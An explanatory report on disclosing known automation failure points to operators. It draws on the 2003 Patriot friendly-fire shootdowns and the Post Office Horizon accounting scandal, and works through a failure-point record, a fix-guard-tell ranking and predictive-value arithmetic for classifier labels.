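# Telling operators about known automation failures and giving them a response they can use

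## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what operators had not been told

An automated system that is right almost all the time can still err more often, or more dangerously, under particular conditions. Such a condition is a *failure point*. Developers and testers often find failure points before a system enters service, but the operator may never hear of them. The *operator* is the person who supervises the system in use and can accept, override or stop what it does. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system into use and directs its operators, has to tell them about its failure points and give them something they can do when it fails.

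The US Army's use of the Patriot air defence system is a much-studied case of a deployer that neither told operators about a known automation failure nor gave them a response they could use. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed the three men aboard them. Most accounts attribute both losses to *misclassification*, meaning that Patriot had labelled the aircraft as missiles. Army tests had found that problem years before.

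### Two aircraft

The first aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado, serial number ZG710, returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the public summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun his descent, at a little under 18,000 feet, when the Patriot missile hit. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried the object electronically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

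Two days later a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown disagree. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the version of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which also entered the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the headquarters ordered a launch. In 2007, John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns,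 also wrote that the jet had been misclassified. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) gives a different account, in which the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew to the reported position, where its seeker found no missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

The two versions call for different warnings. An operator who has been told that aircraft sometimes show up as missiles will look for signs of an aircraft. A false track has no object behind it, so the operator needs to check whether any other radar has detected it.

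### How Patriot labels a track, and what it leaves to the crew

Patriot's radar detects and follows an object, and the system keeps a running record of it called a *track*. The next steps are classification, which determines what the object is (aircraft, ballistic missile, anti-radiation missile), and identification, which determines whose it is. The Ministry of Defence explains that Patriot identifies hostile missiles by comparing the track's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria in its software. One criterion is the lack of a reply to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends out a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The two judgements therefore depend on each other, and a friendly aircraft whose transponder isn't working fits the criteria for a missile a little more closely.

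In the Tornado's case, both the missile classification and the identification friend or foe (IFF) check went wrong. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely in its power supply, so it did not answer the encrypted query (Mode 4). The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted query (Mode 1) that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile and fired on.

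The crew's next step depended on the operating mode. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes an operator can still abort a missile in flight. The engagement logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against the first salvo of a nuclear war, where almost anything in the sky would be hostile and tolerance for error was very high. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered air. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic once it is running. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use that mode. The Army came to rely on it from the 1991 Gulf War onwards, because an engagement against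 a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to work through by hand.

The Ministry of Defence does not say which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was operating in. It calls the battery "autonomous", but means that it was cut off from its headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the operating protocol across the war as "largely automatic".

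The crew's job in such a system is *supervisory control*, which means monitoring the machine as it acts and intervening when necessary. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this because they must keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens and then, without warning, make a decision that requires a full understanding of the situation. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army Research Laboratory's review, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

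The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who will run them.) The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first detection and the first appearance of the missile symbol, but neither the Ministry nor Hawley explains the figure given. The difference matters to anyone designing a response, because a minute might leave time for a radio call to another unit, while ten seconds leaves time for very little beyond agreeing or refusing.

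### What the Army already knew

Hawley's central factual claim is that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's automated engagement logic to be prone to misclassifying tracks. He gives no dates or error rates, but other sources supply some of this detail. CBS News reported a 1996 Pentagon document that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" (firing on one's own side) in tests in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* describes one of these, a joint evaluation in March 2000 in which Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that in a July 2003 briefing, a few months after the shootdowns, the Army acknowledged that it already knew from exercises and tests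 that Patriot's identification had low reliability.

These sources do not all concern the same fault. When the Defense Science Board remarked that poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", it was writing about a failure of identification. Mode 4 IFF had done badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley's tests concern classification as well. The exercise reports establish that Patriot aimed at friendly aircraft, but not whether identification or classification had failed. So the Army knew of at least two failure points. The board is an independent official source for the first, IFF, but the case that the Army knew about misclassification rests more heavily on Hawley.

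According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the misclassification, and information about it did not reach operator training, the Army's written tactics, techniques and procedures, or units' own standing operating procedures. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, such as ways to recognise an aircraft that does not answer an IFF query. Meanwhile, everyone assumed that the crew would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked whether a crew could. When tests did expose problems with how crews performed, the usual response was to call them training issues for someone to fix later, and Hawley writes that most were never fixed.

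Hawley also found a bureaucratic reason that could plausibly have kept a well-documented fault from reaching the operators in a control van. If an Army test exposes a fault in hardware or software, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan, and the system's release depends on it. If the test exposes a fault in training or procedures, the evaluators can notify the commands responsible, but those commands don't have to produce a plan or even reply. Hawley saw this first-hand in a test of new Patriot software after the war, so it is evidence of how the Army handled such findings in general, and only indirect evidence of what happened to the misclassification results of the 1990s.

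### Trusting the system

The Army also taught crews to believe Patriot's classifications. Patriot came out of the 1991 Gulf War with a high reputation for shooting down Iraqi Scuds, though later analyses rated its performance much lower. Hawley argues that the apparent success made the Army's air defenders content to leave the classification problem unsolved. He quotes the resulting creed from the Army's investigation: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Users could keep believing that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

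The Ministry of Defence describes the training in almost the same words. This is some corroboration, but the British and American inquiries shared their evidence, so the phrase may well have a single origin. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, because the Army had prepared for a heavy missile attack that would leave no time for anything else. In the actual war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

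Hawley calls the result *automation bias*, meaning unwarranted reliance on an automated system's output. Operators stop watching closely and go along with what the machine recommends. The evidence for this is stronger in the F/A-18 shootdown than in the other. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which found that the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Central Command's account also supports this explanation. The operators took agreement between two batteries and a headquarters as confirmation, but if similar software was making a similar mistake in each place, that agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

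The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado are harder to fault. They made the one electronic check they had, and the result was consistent with a missile. Their reliance on the label was mistaken, but whether it was unwarranted depends on what they had reason to believe about the system, which they had learned from their trainers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by the research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, another air defence system, and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can each build automation bias into an organisation.

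### Why Hawley does not mainly blame the crews

By Hawley's account, concept developers, software engineers, procedure writers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions that mattered years before anyone fired, and the crews then did what their training and commanders had encouraged. The Army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions, and its own investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the most surprising thing about the assessment was that it contained no surprises.

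The other part of the argument is that the operator's job changed gradually. Patriot began as a system that people operated mostly by hand, one step beyond its predecessor. Over 25 years the Army added automation to meet faster and more varied threats, and the operator's role shifted to supervisory control without anyone deciding that it should. Training, procedures and staffing stayed much the same. On this view, the Army had changed the job without telling the people doing it.

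The official findings on the Tornado are compatible with this. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Britain's junior defence minister, Ivor Caplin, said in a statement to Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The RAF board identified contributory factors ranging from the classification criteria to the routes that planners had given returning aircraft.

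Someone could reasonably object to this argument in the case of the F/A-18. According to Hawley, an Army board thought that the tactical director, the officer directing the engagement from the battalion's command post, had enough evidence to call the missile off after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley attributes the board's judgment to hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, which is consistent with his account because a commander may decline a board's recommendation. But the operators still bear some responsibility, given the finding that usable evidence was on the display and the later finding that the operator did not examine it. Hawley's position allows for this, since he warns only against laying *too much* blame on the operators.

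He also has a stake in this account. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning of trouble if the Army kept using the automatic mode, and he argued the point with system and training developers without success. The shootdowns vindicated him. But his 2007 report also criticizes his own profession for never raising these problems in some twenty years of assessing Patriot.

### Not told, or told to no effect

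Hawley leaves open whether users were not told about the misclassification problem, or were told and "little effective responsive action was taken".

The public record does not show whether the crews had been told about misclassification. The Army's investigation reports are classified, and so is the full report of the Defense Science Board, which said that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. Hawley read the investigation reports, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from him. But Vane had asked him how the air defence branch had got into such a position, and he deliberately did not reconstruct what each operator knew and did. The closest thing to direct evidence about either crew is a Ministry of Defence statement that the battery that shot down the Tornado had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not threats specific to Iraq or false alarms.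 The crew could have received that training whether or not it had been told about misclassification.

The word "users" is part of the difficulty, because Hawley applies it to a whole community that includes the offices that write requirements and design training as well as the units in the field. His two possibilities may therefore both be true. He says this community acquiesced in the developers' lack of urgency about classification accuracy, which is hard to do without knowing about it. He also says users were allowed to go on believing that Patriot did not make such mistakes. The most likely explanation, though this is only an interpretation, is that the offices knew about the problem but less of that knowledge reached the crews in the vans.

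Some operators found out for themselves that the system's labels could be wrong. The television reporter Robert Riggs, who spent the war with a Patriot battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews were seeing "spurious targets", some of which did not exist and some of which were American aircraft labeled as ballistic missiles. He describes crews who were left wondering which targets were real and had no settled way of telling when a label was wrong. His account does not connect these crews with either shootdown.

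The two failures need different repairs. If nobody has told the operators, somebody must own the test results and have a duty to turn them into a *notification* (any message that tells operators of a failure point) and make sure it arrives. If operators have the message and nothing changes, repeating it more forcefully will not help. They need a *response plan*, a prepared answer that states the *cue* they can perceive in time, the check to make, the action to take, who may take it and how long it takes. Supplying one may mean changing equipment or rules of engagement, which a training office cannot do by itself. A deployer that mistakes the second failure for the first will keep issuing bulletins and may sincerely record the problem as dealt with.

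A warning alone would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado. If they had read that morning that a descending friendly aircraft can appear as an anti-radiation missile, they would still have seen the same symbol that night. Their check was IFF, which would have received no reply, just as with a real missile. They could have asked for a wider view of the airspace, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Their remaining option was to wait. The RAF board thought that waiting would probably have worked, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change and Patriot would then have reclassified it. But doctrine called for early engagement, the rules allowed the crew to fire, and if the symbol was right, waiting might kill them. Nothing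 public suggests that anyone had worked out for them how long they could safely hold fire.

The two men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, had the reverse problem. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, although the board found the instructions on flying without it misleading. But the crew could use them only if they knew the IFF had failed, and certain power faults in the equipment may have produced no warning in the cockpit. The head of RAF Strike Command afterwards asked for a cockpit warning that covered every failure mode, and for every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off.

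## Listing known failure points and choosing which to report

The Army's knowledge of Patriot's faults was spread across test reports, exercise results and the experience of crews in the field. A deployer that wants to warn its operators has to gather such knowledge into one list and then decide how to handle each fault, because telling the operators is often not the best option.

### Where to look

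Test reports are the natural place to start, because testers control the conditions and can often trace an error to its cause. They leave out failures that depend on conditions the testers did not think to vary. They may also cover the machine without its crew. According to Hawley, no Army test checked whether operators could compensate for Patriot's misclassifications.

Reports from the field fill some of that gap, but people can report only what they notice. Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office installed in its branches in 2000, had a fault in 2010 that made a discrepancy vanish from the branch's screen while it remained in the central accounts. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019), the judge in a later lawsuit, pointed out that *subpostmasters*, who run branches under contract to the Post Office, could not have reported the mismatch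 because they would not have known about it. One of them did report the visible part, a discrepancy of £109.

An organisation can also receive reports and not pass them to the people who could find the cause. When another Horizon fault appeared in 2011, the two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office. It wrote off the sums and did not ask Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, to investigate. The fault came back a year later, and this time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, whose engineers found the cause in three days.

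Near misses, in which the system errs but someone or something prevents the harm, are especially useful because they also show what a successful recovery looks like. But they leave few records. For example, an operator who correctly overrides a label may see no reason to write it down.

Developers' error logs usually hold the most detail, but support staff write them to close incidents and may blame the user. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found Fujitsu records whose conclusions contradicted what engineers and Post Office auditors had seen in the branch. In one case, Fujitsu blamed the user when Horizon had doubled a foreign currency discrepancy. Anyone compiling a list from such a log should read the incident descriptions and give little weight to the closing codes.

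The last source is operators' workarounds. If a crew always restarts a machine before a certain task, or ignores one of its alarms, a failure point probably explains the habit. Operators may be wrong about the cause, and they may not mention a workaround that breaks a rule. A good workaround also makes the fault look rarer than it is, because people stop reporting it.

The list should have one entry per condition, not one per incident, or a recurring fault will look like several unrelated ones. Coyne, the subpostmasters' IT expert, thought this had happened with one Horizon fault, which persisted for years without Fujitsu making any "comprehensive linkage" between its appearances. The Post Office disputed his account, saying it was incomplete.

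### A one-page record

Each failure point then gets a one-page record. An invented example shows how to fill one in. A ground-based air defence unit uses a classifier that labels each radar track "aircraft" or "missile" on the operator's display, based on the track's height, speed and path. The operator can accept the label, override it or stop an engagement. The classifier is usually right, but it sometimes labels steeply descending friendly aircraft as missiles.

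| Field | What belongs there | Entry for the track classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | When the system errs, in terms that someone can observe or measure | A friendly aircraft descends steeply, for example on its return to an airfield within radar range |
| Wrong output | What the system does, and in which direction it errs | It labels the aircraft "missile" |
| Cue | What the operator can perceive in time | The display showed the same track in level flight at an aircraft's speed before the missile label appeared. There is no cue if the radar first detects the aircraft already descending |
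| Frequency | How often the condition arises, and how often the system then errs | Blank |
| Consequence | The worst credible result | The operator authorises a launch that kills a friendly crew |
| Evidence | Where the knowledge comes from, and how good it is | Developer's trials with friendly aircraft; one near miss in service, when an operator held fire after a radio call |
| Response | The check, the action, who may take it and how long it takes | Blank |
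| Owner | One person with the power to change procedures | The unit's chief of operations |
| Review date | When the owner must look at it again | Six months after issue, or at the next software release if that is sooner |

The condition has to be specific. "Reduced accuracy on difficult tracks" is true of any classifier, and nobody could act on it. The cue is usually the hardest field to fill, and a deployer should not invent one. In this example, the operator has a cue for only some of the misclassified aircraft, so a warning cannot solve the whole problem.

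The owner should be someone at the deployer, because a developer can't change a unit's procedures. A record with a blank response field may be good enough for an engineer, but it isn't ready to go to an operator.

### Fix, guard or tell

The developer and deployer can fix the system so it no longer makes the error, add a safeguard that works whether or not the operator notices the error, or tell the operator about the failure point.

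ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, ranks three ways to control a risk. A manufacturer must first look for a design that is safe in itself. Where that is not practicable, it adds protective measures to the device or the manufacturing process. The last option is to provide safety information, meaning warnings and instructions, with training where appropriate. Manufacturers may combine the three, but they should not rely on a warning about a hazard they could reasonably have removed. ISO 12100, the standard for machinery, uses much the same order.

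For the track classifier, a fix might be to retrain it on more examples of friendly aircraft in steep descent. A guard might be a rule in the software that prevents automatic firing at any track in the corridor that returning aircraft use. (The guard has a cost, since a real missile could come down the same corridor.)

Information ranks last because it leaves the hazard in place. The retraining, if it works, protects every crew on every shift. A warning helps only if the operator on duty has received it, remembers it, recognises the condition under pressure and has time to act, and all of this has to happen again the next time, with a different operator. Warnings are also cheap for the manufacturer, which is a reason to be suspicious of one when there is no sign that anybody tried the alternatives.

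Still, none of this justifies silence while operators wait for a fix, because a warning that is of little use for a month may be very useful if the fault lasts for years. Fujitsu had a correction for the vanishing discrepancy ready for release about a month after the £109 report. Another fault, known as Callendar Square after a branch in Falkirk, took far longer. It could cause errors in the accounts when a subpostmaster moved cash between separate holdings within a branch, and it came from another company's software, so Fujitsu needed that company to fix it. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". The Post Office maintained that its effects ended in 2006, but Fraser found that they lasted from 2000 until 2010, when the Post Office replaced that version of Horizon.

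Fixes can also introduce errors. The 2011 fault, whose first reports the Post Office wrote off, began in July of that year when, to fix a different problem, Fujitsu changed how Horizon archived its records. The change left some records from late 2010 in the table that Horizon used for branch trading statements. When the same trading period recurred at the end of 2011, Horizon treated those year-old figures as current, and one branch showed a false loss of £9,799.88. Operators therefore need to know when a fix arrives, and someone has to check whether it removed the old failure point or only moved it.

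### Which failure points operators should hear about

Nobody can keep hundreds of failure points in mind, so the deployer has to choose which to report. The choice should depend on how often each error will occur, how bad it would be, and whether the operator can act on it.

Frequency here means the number of times this deployer's operators will meet the condition, multiplied by the share of those occasions on which the system errs. It varies from place to place. A classifier that fails on steep descents hardly matters to a unit that is far from any friendly airfield, and matters every day to one beside a busy runway. Severity means the worst outcome that could credibly follow. An operator can act if there is a cue, a check, an action, the authority to take it and enough time. These considerations give the following rule:

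- If the operator can act and the error could kill someone or do other irreversible harm, tell the operator, however rare the error is.
- If the operator can act and the harm is smaller, tell the operator when the error is frequent enough for the total harm to matter. Put the rest in a list that operators can search.
- If the operator cannot act, tell whoever can, and move the failure point up the queue for a fix or a guard.
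- If nobody can act in time, stop using the system under that condition, or restrict what it may do.

The deployer often has to choose which failure points to report without knowing how frequently they occur. For a severe error, it is safer to assume that it occurs often enough to report, and to revise the decision once figures are available. The message about each chosen failure point also has to be actionable, simple and significant.

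When the operator has no cue that the classifier may be wrong, the people to tell are the commander who sets the firing rules, the planners who route returning aircraft, and the pilots, who may be able to descend less steeply. The routing of returning aircraft was a contributory factor in the Tornado shootdown.

Operators who cannot act on a failure point should usually still hear that it exists and who is dealing with it. Otherwise they may report the system's output to others as more certain than it is. The case for telling them is much stronger if they will have to answer for the error afterwards, as the Post Office's subpostmasters did.

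### Horizon and its Known Error Log

Subpostmasters only partly fit the description of an operator, because they supervised Horizon's accounts for their own branches but had almost no power to override it. At the end of each trading period, every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. Fraser writes that if the count fell short by less than £150, the subpostmaster had to put in the money. If the shortfall was larger, the subpostmaster could instead "settle centrally", which basically meant asking for time to pay. A branch that did neither could not trade in the next period. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. A subpostmaster who disagreed could ring a helpline, but the disputed figure stayed in Horizon.

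The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for unexplained shortfalls, which it attributed to carelessness, fault or crime. It suspended or dismissed some and prosecuted others.

Meanwhile, Fujitsu's support staff recorded each new problem in the *Known Error Log*, a searchable database on the company's intranet. If the problem occurred again, the record of the new incident referred back to that entry. According to an operations manual from January 2001, all four levels of technical support could use the log, but subpostmasters did not see it. The log was technically sensible and close to the list that a deployer would want. But Fujitsu had built it to help engineers deal with incidents, and nobody seems to have been responsible for turning its entries into warnings for branches.

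Horizon itself did not alert subpostmasters to its faults. Fraser concluded that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu had told any subpostmaster in the network about the Callendar Square fault, and that they should ordinarily have done so. The Post Office replied that Fujitsu's automatic reports picked up instances of the fault and that affected branches were made good. Fraser pointed to the many subpostmasters who had rung in with discrepancies themselves. The Post Office's reply also fails to account for any instances the reports missed, because a subpostmaster who doesn't know that a fault exists has no reason to question the resulting debt.

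The Post Office also misunderstood the log, or at least misdescribed it. In 2016, when subpostmasters led by Alan Bates were preparing to sue, their solicitors asked for the log by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were not relevant. In 2017 the Post Office pleaded that the log covered minor issues. Its barrister gave the example of a printer that needed a kick on the left-hand side. The Post Office also pleaded that the log was outside its control and that, to the best of its knowledge, nothing in it could affect a branch's accounts.

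Both sides' IT experts inspected the log and found it highly relevant. Worden, the Post Office's expert, called it "a rich source of evidence". Fraser held that many entries concerned faults that could affect branch accounts, and that the Post Office had always had a contractual right to the log. In October 2019, months after the trial, the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 more entries, which were earlier versions that Fujitsu had said it no longer held.

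So both Fujitsu and the Post Office failed to pass on some of what they knew. Fujitsu gave the Post Office inaccurate information about the log, and Fraser noted with concern that Fujitsu staff had discussed whether to tell the Post Office certain damaging facts about Horizon. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu to diagnose faults, but passed on little of what it did know. Fraser said its insistence that Horizon could not be to blame was the modern equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat. He found a material risk that both the original version of Horizon and the online version used from 2010 to 2017 had caused shortfalls, but accepted that the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust.

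Fraser expressly did not decide who at the Post Office had known what, and when, but the public inquiry has begun to. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out that Horizon could show losses or gains that were not real. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known that Horizon was capable of such errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that it was not. That volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and with redress. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the other five volumes, which will cover events from Horizon's beginnings, were still some months from completion. The inquiry has therefore not yet published its detailed account of who decided to keep quiet.

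Subpostmasters could have done little with a warning on their own. Fraser found that they could not have investigated the faults at issue with the data Horizon gave them, which for transaction logs went back only 42 days at first and later 60. The most useful check was the *audit data*, Fujitsu's secure record of what had happened at the counter, including the keys pressed. In 2012 the Post Office's ordinary management data recorded a subpostmaster in Lepton as having reversed a bill payment of £76.09. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant, and the audit data proved him right. Only the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for these data. By the rule above, it should therefore have warned the branches and also its helpline staff, investigators and prosecutors, who could have ordered the check before they demanded money or brought a charge.

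### Reasons for withholding

Of the reasons for not reporting a known fault, fear of liability is the best documented in the Horizon case. *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes*, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), lists the impacts of the vanishing discrepancy. Branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the fault became widely known. The fault might also affect current court cases about Horizon's data, and it could give branches "ammunition" to blame the system for future discrepancies. Computer Weekly, which reported on the notes when lawyers raised them in court, dates them to August 2010. The following February, a Fujitsu engineer, Jenkins, recorded in *Receipts and Payments Mismatch* (2011) that the Post Office wanted a step-by-step "storyboard" to explain the fault to senior management and, if necessary, the press.

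The worry about ammunition had some basis, because some subpostmasters with a real shortfall would have blamed the fault. But the Post Office could have told the cases apart by consulting the audit data, and it was reluctant to do so. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that this deterred staff from asking. Information about the fault mattered most in the court cases, where the court was deciding whether to trust Horizon's figures or the subpostmaster's account. The Post Office did not avoid liability by staying silent either, and by 2018 it was calling the subpostmasters' lawsuit "an existential threat" to its business.

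Protecting confidence in the system is a weaker reason because it assumes that the confidence is deserved. Fraser found that the online version's record before 2017 did not justify the confidence that the Post Office routinely expressed. The Post Office had also avoided finding out whether that confidence was justified. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, the Post Office executive Ismay had instructions to report only positive reasons for assurance. He said that the Post Office decided against an external review partly because the reviewers would attach "significant caveats". Subpostmasters needed to know about those caveats.

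The case for secrecy is stronger in air defence than in a post office, because an enemy who learned that crews hold fire on certain descending tracks might try to make a missile follow a similar track. That risk justifies classifying the notification and restricting who receives it, but not withholding it from the crew, who already handle secret material and will decide whether to fire. The notification can also give the cue and the response without explaining how the classifier works or how often it fails.

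Overload is the strongest objection to telling operators about known faults, but few of those faults may need reporting. Fujitsu had more than 218,000 incident records, and sending even a small part of them to every branch would have buried anything important. However, the two experts in the Horizon case agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct faults causing lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Even 29 faults over some eighteen years would have meant fewer than two notices a year. The experts had the benefit of hindsight, and a support engineer in 2003 would have found it harder to tell which entries mattered. Someone therefore needs to sort the log as it grows, checking for faults that could affect branch accounts.

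## Stating reliability and misclassification risk in figures operators can use

A deployer that reports a failure point also has to tell operators how likely the error is. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is close to useless for an operator looking at a missile symbol.

The invented air defence classifier labels each radar track "aircraft" or "missile". Suppose it correctly labels 98% of missiles but mislabels 1% of friendly aircraft as missiles, and a unit tracks 5 missiles and 500 friendly aircraft. On average, the classifier will correctly label 4.9 of the missiles and 495 of the aircraft, so its accuracy is 99%. But a broken classifier that labelled every track "aircraft" would also be 99% accurate, because 500 of the 505 tracks are aircraft, and it would miss every missile.

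An operator who sees "missile" wants to know how often that label is right. Only about ten tracks have the label, of which 4.9 are real missiles and 5 are friendly aircraft, so it is right about 49% of the time.

### The formula

Four quantities are involved here:

- The *hit rate* is the share of missiles that the classifier labels "missile" (98%).
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of friendly aircraft that it labels "missile" (1%).
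- The *base rate* is the share of all tracks that really are missiles (5 in 505, or about 1%).
- The *predictive value* of the missile label is the share of tracks with that label that really are missiles (49%).

The hit rate and the predictive value are easy to confuse, because both concern missiles that the classifier labelled correctly. The hit rate divides that number by all the missiles, and the predictive value divides it by all the missile labels. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

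$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose the unit comes under heavier attack and tracks 50 missiles along with the same 500 aircraft. The same classifier labels 49 of the missiles correctly and still mislabels 5 aircraft as missiles. Its accuracy is still 99%, but about 91% of its missile labels are now right because missiles make up a larger share of the tracks.

Operators can find the number of correct missile labels per false one more quickly by multiplying the ratio of missiles to aircraft by 98, because the hit rate is 98 times the false-alarm rate. With 5 missiles and 500 aircraft, the result is 0.98 correct missile labels for every false one. With 50 missiles and 500 aircraft, it is 9.8.

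*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives a similar example from airport security. In it, 1% of bags contain a threat, and a detector catches 95% of threats and passes 95% of harmless bags. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real threat is only 16%.

The Army had trained its Patriot crews for a heavy missile attack, in which, by the same arithmetic, a missile label would usually have been right. The trust they learned might have suited such an attack much better than the war they fought, which had few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

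The "aircraft" label has its own predictive value, so operators need a figure for each label. With 5 missiles present, the "aircraft" label is wrong roughly once in 5,000 times, and with 50 missiles present, roughly once in 500.

If a missile label has a predictive value of 49%, there is about an even chance that a missile is on its way. That is too serious for the operator to ignore, but the label is wrong often enough that a check is worth several seconds, if the operator has them.

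### Splitting the figure by condition

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average. Suppose the classifier mislabelled 5 of 500 friendly aircraft in the developer's trials, and 4 of those 5 were among the 40 aircraft that were descending steeply. The false-alarm rate is then 10% for steep descents and about 0.2% for the other 460 aircraft. The operator needs to know that false alarms are much more likely during steep descents, which the overall rate does not show.

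The split also shows that a deployer cannot simply copy the developer's false-alarm rate, because its units may see more or fewer steep descents than the trials included.

| Missiles | Friendly aircraft | Of which descending steeply | Correct missile labels | False missile labels | Share of missile labels that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 40 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 49% | 99% |
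| 50 | 500 | 40 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 91% | 99% |
| 5 | 500 | None | 4.9 | 1.1 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 4.9 | 25.5 | 16% | 95% |

Real missiles may descend steeply too. If all 5 missiles do, the steeply descending tracks will carry 4.9 correct missile labels and 4 false ones, so about 55% of those labels are right. A notice that only told operators to distrust missile labels on steep descents would make them doubt the tracks most likely to be missiles. Operators also need a cue that separates aircraft from missiles, such as earlier level flight at an aircraft's speed. Ideally the developer would use its trial data to work out how often the missile label is wrong when that cue is present.

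### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

Of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, nine were of ballistic missiles and two (18%) were of friendly aircraft. The 18% figure is alarming and, on this count, correct, but it is easy to misread.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from roughly 2% to 52%. The record is therefore compatible with a rare fault and with a system that engages a friend in about half of its engagements. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since faults in software and training would have affected many batteries at once.

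The 18 per cent figure is a share of engagements, not the chance that Patriot would mistake a given friendly aircraft for a missile. Calculating that chance would require the number of friendly tracks that Patriot's radars followed. Dividing the two losses by the coalition's roughly 41,000 sorties, which gives about 1 in 20,000, doesn't measure it either, because many of those flights presumably never came near a Patriot battery. The count of two also excludes aircraft that Patriot mislabelled without firing at them, and the F-16 that a battery locked on to but did not shoot down.

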